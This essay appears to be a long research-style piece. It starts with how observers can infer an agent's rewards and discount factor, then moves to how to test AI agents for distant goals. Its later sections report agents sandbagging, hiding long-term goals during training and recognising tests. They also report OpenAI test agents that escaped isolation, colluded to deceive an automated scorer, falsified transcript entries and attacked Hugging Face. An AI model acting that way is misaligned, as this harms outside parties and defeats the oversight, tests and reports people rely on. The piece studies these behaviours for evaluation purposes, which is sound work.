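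All these results assume that the observer knows the discount factors. An observer with enough control over the environment can avoid that assumption, at least while measuring the rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never affects behaviour, so no experiment can detect the difference. The observer can resolve the other kind by testing the agent in the right environment.

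Their method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one forever or move to its partner forever. Each round halves the number of candidates, so seven rounds find the best of 100 states, and another seven find the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. Seven more rounds, each testing all the remaining states at once, determine each reward to within about 1% of the range.

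The discount factor has no effect on these choices, because every option gives a steady reward starting at the next step. If the agent always chooses optimally, an observer could therefore separate the two unknowns by measuring the rewards first and then introducing delays to measure γ. But this would not work for the mouse, because an experimenter cannot offer having enough food in January as an immediate alternative to cheese in October.

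Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one maze, an agent takes the shortest route to a square x, and the experimenter cannot tell whether a square y on the way is rewarding too. In another, y is four steps away and x is eleven, and the agent goes to y. Since the agent can stay wherever it ends up, the experimenter can infer that y is worth more than γ^7 times as much as x, where γ is the discount factor. That is 21% of x's value if γ is 0.8, but 48% if γ is 0.9, so an experimenter limited to walls again needs to know the discount factor to tell how much y is worth relative to x.

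In their simulations, the maze had 100 squares, one with a reward of 10 and five with a reward of 1, and the agent's discount factor was 0.8. They tried many settings of a standard method to infer the rewards from one maze at a time. Even with the best settings, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5.

### Several agents that want the same thing

An observer can also learn from a group of agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive-care doctors who take patients off ventilators more or less quickly. The paper assumes that the doctors have the same goal but differ in how much they prioritise immediate changes in the patient's condition. The observer has to infer the shared reward function and each agent's discount factor together.

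Their first method extends a standard one that looks for rewards under which each observed action beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The obvious extension adds up these margins for all the agents and also searches over their discount factors. This can produce a degenerate solution. In a test with three agents, it gave discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, although the last two agents behaved differently. Two agents with the same rewards and the same discount factor can choose differently only if their options are equally good, so the solution implied a tie between the options where these two agents differed. Such a solution could still score well because a wide margin for one agent could make up for having none for another in the total.

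Yao and colleagues fix this by first finding the situations in which each agent's action can be strictly better than the alternatives. They then maximise the smallest margin by which the actions beat the alternatives across those situations, so that no agent's action can merely tie. They search over discount factors and calculate the best rewards for each candidate.

Their second method is for agents whose mistakes follow a softmax rule. Each set of discount factors gives a system of linear equations for the rewards. If the discount factors are wrong, the equations may have no solution, and the observer can then reject those discount factors. But the equations may also have exactly one solution, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong reward function. Each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors should be easier to reject in a larger group.

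The researchers tested this in three small worlds. In the simplest, an agent can go straight to a reward of 10, or first stop at a place worth 6 or a harder-to-reach place worth 7. Going straight is best if γ is below 0.43, the stop worth 6 is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the stop worth 7 is best above 0.88.

With three agents, the researchers checked every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In each of the three worlds, only the true combination allowed any reward function to reproduce all the policies. With two agents in the simplest world, every pair of different discount factors had its own reward function that reproduced both policies, so the agents' behaviour showed only that their discount factors differed. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors when the researchers used them to choose actions in new environments.

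In practice the second method was less accurate than the result for three agents suggests, because it accepted any solution that matched the behaviour closely enough. In the simplest world, it estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. It did better in a world where agents walk beside a cliff to reach a reward, estimating 0, 0.31 and 0.55 when the true values were 0, 0.2 and 0.52. Both methods put the agents in the right order in all three worlds.

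An error in the discount factor that looks moderate for one step becomes very large over many. Mistaking a factor of 0.5 for 0.82 overstates the weight of a reward ten steps away about 140 times. An observer who used this method on several mice, and had reason to believe they wanted the same things, could learn which one looked furthest ahead, but probably not whether any of them looked as far ahead as January.

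### Variables that affect only the future

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people repeatedly choose between a few options with later consequences, such as keeping an old machine or replacing it. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that an observer could recover the discount factor with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable does not enter a particular part of the model. Their restriction applied to a quantity that mixes present and future payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2020) regard this kind of restriction as hard to interpret and to satisfy in applications. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, they instead place the restriction on immediate utility. The observer finds two situations in which an option gives the same immediate utility but leads to different prospects. If people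 choose differently in the two situations, they must give some weight to the future.

In the waiting example, the size of the later portion is such a variable. Suppose the mouse chooses in the softmax way with rationality β. The log-odds of waiting (the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of not waiting) are then

β × (γ^n × value of the later portion + value of waiting n steps − value of 1 unit now)

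Increasing the later portion from 2 units to 3 changes only the first term inside the brackets. If β is 2 and γ is 0.9, this raises the log-odds by 1.18 when the wait is five steps and by 0.70 when it is ten. Their ratio is 0.59, which is γ^5, so γ is 0.9. The observer did not need to know β, how pleasant waiting is, or what the extra unit of food is worth, because these cancel out. A mouse with γ = 0 that waits only for the warmth would not respond to the larger portion.

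However, Abbring and Daljord prove that although each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor γ is the only unknown, this equation can have several solutions. Suppose, for example, that a sign tells the mouse that waiting will gain it 1 extra unit at the next step and lose it 1 unit at the step after. The sign changes the value of waiting by γ − γ². If the observer measures a change of 0.16, γ could be either 0.2 or 0.8, so the mouse could be very impatient or quite patient. The observer could find out which by using a second sign with different timing.

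The restriction can also be wrong, and sometimes the observer can tell from the data. In the same case, γ − γ² can never exceed 0.25. If the sign raised the value of waiting by 0.4, no discount factor could explain it, and the observer would have to conclude that the sign had some other effect on the mouse.

Estimating more complicated forms of discounting takes more exclusion restrictions. People with a present bias discount everything that isn't immediate by an additional factor, on top of the usual discount for each step, so the observer has two discount factors to estimate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that estimating both requires at least two exclusion restrictions. One variable can supply several of them if it takes enough different values.

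Exclusion restrictions resemble the screening-off condition in the theorem of MacDermott and colleagues, because both assume that certain arrows are missing from the causal graph. Screening off requires every path from the agent's decision to the distant outcome to pass through the near variables. An exclusion restriction requires a variable to have no arrow into the immediate reward, so that it can influence the decision only through what the agent expects later. Screening off gives an upper limit on a score, whereas an exclusion restriction helps to measure how much weight the agent gives to later outcomes.

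The damp burrow from the previous section works as a test only if the damp affects the agent's near-term behaviour solely through its effect on later outcomes (an exclusion restriction). This condition fails if the damp also makes the fresh cheese smell bad.

### Other ways of discounting

Everything so far, apart from present bias, assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor γ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people and other animals better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, a fraction that falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

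Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits at the step after that give 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

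The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how it deals with changes in its preferences. A "resolute" agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership and then goes home, because it failed to predict that its preferences would change. A "sophisticated" agent predicts this change and never buys the membership. All three have the same rewards and discount function. An exponential discounter with γ below 0.59 would not buy the membership either, so someone who saw only the sophisticated agent's choice could mistake it for an agent that gives little weight to later outcomes.

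Skalse and Abate then ask how much an observer could learn about an agent's rewards with unlimited data and full knowledge of its discount function. They consider agents of all three types that make softmax mistakes, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In almost all such environments, for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour in an agent that discounts differently. The two agents only need to differ in how much they value the next step's reward relative to the current one. So an observer who watched an impatient mouse forever in one environment still could not work out from its behaviour what a more patient mouse with the same rewards would do.

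### Extrapolating beyond the window

Even a precise estimate of the discount factor describes only the delays that the observer tested. The behaviour of the mouse that waited five steps but not ten fits several discount functions, which give different weights to a reward 100 steps away. "Bounded planning", another form that Skalse and Abate consider, gives full weight to everything up to some number of steps and none to anything later.

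| Form of discounting | Values that fit both choices | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ^t | γ from 0.871 to 0.933 | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt) | k from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Bounded planning | 5 to 9 steps | 0 |

The possible weights under the exponential form alone differ by a factor of about a thousand. Even the lowest hyperbolic weight is about 49 times the highest exponential one. Testing more delays inside the window would narrow each range and might rule out some of the forms, but it could not rule out a function that matches the data perfectly within the window and changes form afterwards.

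A smooth discount function may also be the wrong model for a distant goal. A mother can spend each month's pay within days and still never touch the money saved for her daughter's education. An observer who estimated her patience from her everyday shopping would conclude that she cared about almost nothing beyond next week. That estimate might fit most of her purchases but would miss the one distant outcome that matters to her, her daughter's education.

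A very valuable outcome can have the same effect even with ordinary exponential discounting. With γ = 0.9 per day, an outcome 100 days away counts for 0.0000266 of its value. But if surviving the winter is worth 100,000 times as much to the mouse as a unit of cheese, it counts for 2.7 units today. This mouse would take one unit of cheese now over two units in ten days, yet it would give up two units today to make sure it survives the winter.

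The mouse's choices about the winter therefore depend on the product of the outcome's value and the weight the mouse gives it. The observer can estimate this product without separating the two, but only from choices that affect the winter. For example, the observer can let the mouse either eat its cheese now or store it, and vary how much the stored cheese improves its chance of surviving. If the mouse understands these changes and always eats the cheese, that is evidence that the winter has little influence on this choice. Tests with five-step and ten-step delays could not have provided this evidence, however many the observer ran.

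## Applying the test to trained AI agents

An observer has to arrange choices to learn how a mouse values the winter, but often already controls the surroundings of an AI agent built on a language model. In such an agent, the model works in a loop, reading the text so far, writing some reasoning and a command, and receiving the result as new text. The agent's policy depends on that text and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The observer can't repeat a mouse's situation exactly, but can start the agent from the same text a thousand times. While the weights stay fixed, each run is a fresh sample of the same policy.

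### Episodes and goals that outlast them

Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and adjusts the weights to make it more likely. Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after that stretch, which have no influence on the adjustments. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, and most are probably much shorter.

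Developers also use the word "episode" for any convenient unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, which may not match Carlsmith's definition. In one of his examples, an agent can each day take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Taking earns 1 more unit that day, so simple training methods that compare rewards within a day teach the agent to take. But Q-learning, another common method, keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. Generous days tend to follow generous days, so the agent has often just received 10 units on the days it gives, and the average for giving can be high enough to keep it giving. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues found this in 2020, when some of their Q-learning agents gave almost 90% of the time. An observer who assumed that training could not favour actions for their effects on later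 days would have expected those agents to be selfish.

### Different motives, the same reward

Suppose developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn the goal "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes" or "get as many coins as possible over all time". Carlsmith points out that both goals can earn the same reward, in which case training does not directly favour either.

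A causal graph from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helps to explain why. Its behavioural selection model treats an AI system's motives as patterns that gain or lose influence in training according to the behaviour they produce. The part of the graph that matters here is a chain:

behaviour in training → reward → influence after training → distant outcome

An agent may want the reward itself, or something that leads to reward, such as a finished task. Or it may want the distant outcome, and seek reward because training preserves systems that earn it and developers then put them to use. If all these motives lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, and developers can't tell from that behaviour which motive the agent has, just as someone who watches the mouse take cheese can't tell why it does so. Unlike that observer, the developers also strengthen whichever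 motive the agent has.

Training can separate the two coin goals if they recommend different behaviour within the ten minutes. An agent that spent the time building a machine to make coins next week would collect none now, and training would weaken that tendency. However, an agent that understood this might collect coins for now to protect its goal. Carlsmith also considers cases in which the longer-term goal earns more reward. For example, a company might immediately reward an agent for decisions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges those decisions well, the agent may earn the most reward by aiming for long-term profit. An observer therefore cannot infer that an agent's goal is short-term just because its training episodes are short.

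### Task length is not goal distance

METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

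These figures describe ability but do not show how distant an outcome has to be before the model stops caring about it. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that helps someone make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The system proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward that the person gives immediately if a proposal looks good. If the person can recognise good steps, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that really lead to the money.

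The plan extends a year ahead because the person approving its steps is thinking that far ahead. An observer who estimated a discount factor from it would be measuring the person's patience and attributing it to the system. To test whether the system wants approval or the money, the observer could have the person start approving steps that sound impressive but lead nowhere. A system that wants approval would supply such steps, whereas one that wants the money would have a reason to object.

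A very short task can also involve a distant outcome. Carlsmith notes that developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade. The refusal takes seconds. One refusal isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot is concerned about the explosion or has a trained habit of refusing such requests.

Some tests isolate the ability to look ahead. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) had two OpenAI models run a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit. Five of the twelve tasks had two versions, one in which the model could earn the most by choosing whatever was best at the time, and one in which it had to keep options open for later quarters. The need to plan lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's results significantly, but noticeably affected GPT-4o on only two of the five tasks. Both models are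 now old, but the paired design would work with newer ones. It measures whether a model can look ahead when its instructions call for it, an ability an agent needs to pursue a distant goal competently. Arike and colleagues do not think that behaviour can settle whether a model has internal processes devoted to goals.

### How fully agents pursue the goals they are given

A low MEG score may mean a weak goal or a clumsy agent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's results with what its own abilities should allow:

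goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, that an agent's abilities should let it average 17 cm, and that its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models had to build the tallest possible tower, or two towers as equal in height as possible, from three to five blocks. To estimate each model's ability, they tested the parts of the task separately, such as measuring a block or carrying out a given building plan. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

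Most models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Each measurement of a block's height had a random error of about 10%, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block would typically be off by 0.8 cm, but the average of nine would be off by only 0.27 cm. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

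The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. A prompt that told one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

However, the measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals effectively, so a low score for the stated goal could be a sign of another goal.

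Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a harder problem. If a model holds back on both the separate parts and the full task, its estimated ability falls along with its results, so it can still score close to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists sandbagging as one reason success at a task is becoming a weaker sign that a system has the goals its developers intended.

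### Whether failures point in one direction

If an agent has a goal that conflicts with its instructions, some of its failures should serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the failures of language models are. They divide a model's average error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

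The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder items tend to take longer, so to control for this they also split the attempts at each item into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves had similar average scores.

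The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. They were more incoherent on the hardest questions, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they are more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

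*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if almost all of them come from variance, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent.

The programming measure shows how far this can go. Suppose a model's code passes a single test with probability p. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

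p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So a model that passes 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that passes 10% of the time has 0.10. If error-incoherence rises as models improve, that doesn't necessarily mean they have become less purposeful.

This does not explain the result about length, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar scores. A model that always passes the same half of a set of tests has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though both pass half the tests on average. Longer runs seem to move models toward the second pattern. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the hot mess paper's conclusion, because they also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the models tested.

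A reply from the paper's side acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for AI alignment. The reply described the measured property more precisely as consistency of errors across samples, which is different from coherence in the toy theorem. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

The measure's main limitation for an observer looking for distant goals is that it examines only errors. An agent that does good work now because this will help it later makes no revealing errors, and according to the first critique, the paper basically assumes that such agents don't exist. Knowing the scatter is still useful, because if long runs are noisy, each decision provides less evidence about any goal and the observer needs more runs to find one.

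### When the agent recognises a test

A language model may behave differently because someone is measuring its goals, which a mouse usually does not do. This can happen because the model has been trained on text about AI testing and can detect that a task looks artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

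The observer has to add a variable to the causal graph for whether the agent thinks it is being tested, with an arrow from that variable to the agent's decisions. The agent may think it is being tested nearly all the time during the observation window, which would leave the observer with almost no data on how it behaves when it thinks otherwise.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of tasks outside tests and in 10% of the tests it fails to recognise, but never in tests it recognises. An observer runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour. Assuming recognition is independent from test to test, the table shows how strongly this record favours a harmless agent over the agent that misbehaves.

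| Tests the agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Odds in favour of a harmless agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003 | about 38,000 to 1 |
| 20.6% | 0.0003 | about 3,900 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 2.7 to 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 to 1 |

In this example, moderate awareness leaves most of the evidence intact, but near-total awareness destroys it. The real situation could be worse than the second row suggests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the most tempting tests may be the easiest to recognise.

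The d-separation theorem's bound covers only decisions made during the testing window, so it does not rule out the agent following a different rule once it thinks the testing is over.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to infer motives from a limited record. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. They used about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

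OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many of these had impossible tasks and worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 later joined the attack.

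METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal solutions. The agents' written reasoning supports this. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a genuine solution would have been no use to them. The attack also grew out of their existing projects on deceiving the scorer.

One episode resembles an experiment that removes the link between a means and its end. A leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in the tasks, and assigned other agents to check. They found no connection, and the leading agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if it wanted access only as a means. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so its run may just have ended.

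The agents thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. METR believes that OpenAI used no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within the first few hours. An observer who assumed that their goal was to pass the task, but didn't know about their false belief, would have seen days of unnecessary effort. The same goal predicts their behaviour much better once the observer accounts for that belief, which the agents' written reasoning revealed.

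Wanting to pass their own tasks does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, in some cases through steps that could help only after their own runs had ended, and one described such a step as altruistic. This looks like evidence of a goal that extends beyond the agent's own run, but many of the agents that took these risks may have had little to lose. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had already lost its chance of a valid score. Another agent gave up a risky plan because it estimated the risk to its own task at above 10% and the possible benefit at below 5%.

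Several explanations for the cooperation remain. METR reports that the agents had a general inclination to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators, suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful for doing so. These explanations predict much of the same behaviour when the other agents want help with the scorer. Their predictions would differ if helping another agent clearly hurt the helper's own task, or if the requests came from someone outside the group.

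METR's main findings can all be explained without a goal about the distant future. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who wrote about altering their transcripts wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the record is a poor test of distant goals. Most of the important agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, so nobody saw what they would have done after a successful deception.

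About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and cannot rule out that they gave a deliberately misleading account.

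The agreed scope excluded the three questions that matter most in testing for a distant goal: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR had no access to it, so the investigators could not change a link and run the model again.

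### Which steps are possible today

Observers can already score simple goals by giving a language model agent a small task with a few clearly defined outcomes, running it many times and comparing its choices with those expected from chance, habit and rival goals. This is much harder for an agent that works for hours with general software tools, because the observer also has to work out what many alternative policies would achieve. In such cases, comparing a few specific goals is more realistic than computing a full MEG score.

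An observer can choose near variables that screen off the distant outcome only if they control what survives the run. Any files, messages or saved notes that remain give the agent another path to that outcome. At Hugging Face, one agent passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, and later agents found the shared messages after the period METR studied. Training creates another path if developers use an agent's output to train a later model. METR did not investigate whether the research model could have influenced public models in this way. An observer could close these paths by running the agent in a sealed environment and deleting everything afterwards, but the isolation might fail, since OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated.

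Coherence tests and interventions are the easiest steps to carry out. The observer can offer copies of an agent the same final outcomes from different starting points, without any copy remembering the others. The observer can also tell half the copies that a near result no longer affects a later one, then use a separate choice to check whether they believe it. The main difficulty is that an agent may see this information as part of a test. If all the copies recognise the test in the same way, running more copies will not help.

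Estimating how much an agent values later outcomes is the least developed step. An observer can ask a model to choose between a result now and a larger one in ten years, but the model never has to wait, and its answer may repeat what people usually say about patience. A better test would make the agent give up something it is already pursuing within the run for a benefit it believes will come after the run ends. Some agents at Hugging Face seem to have faced such choices, but nobody controlled what they stood to lose.
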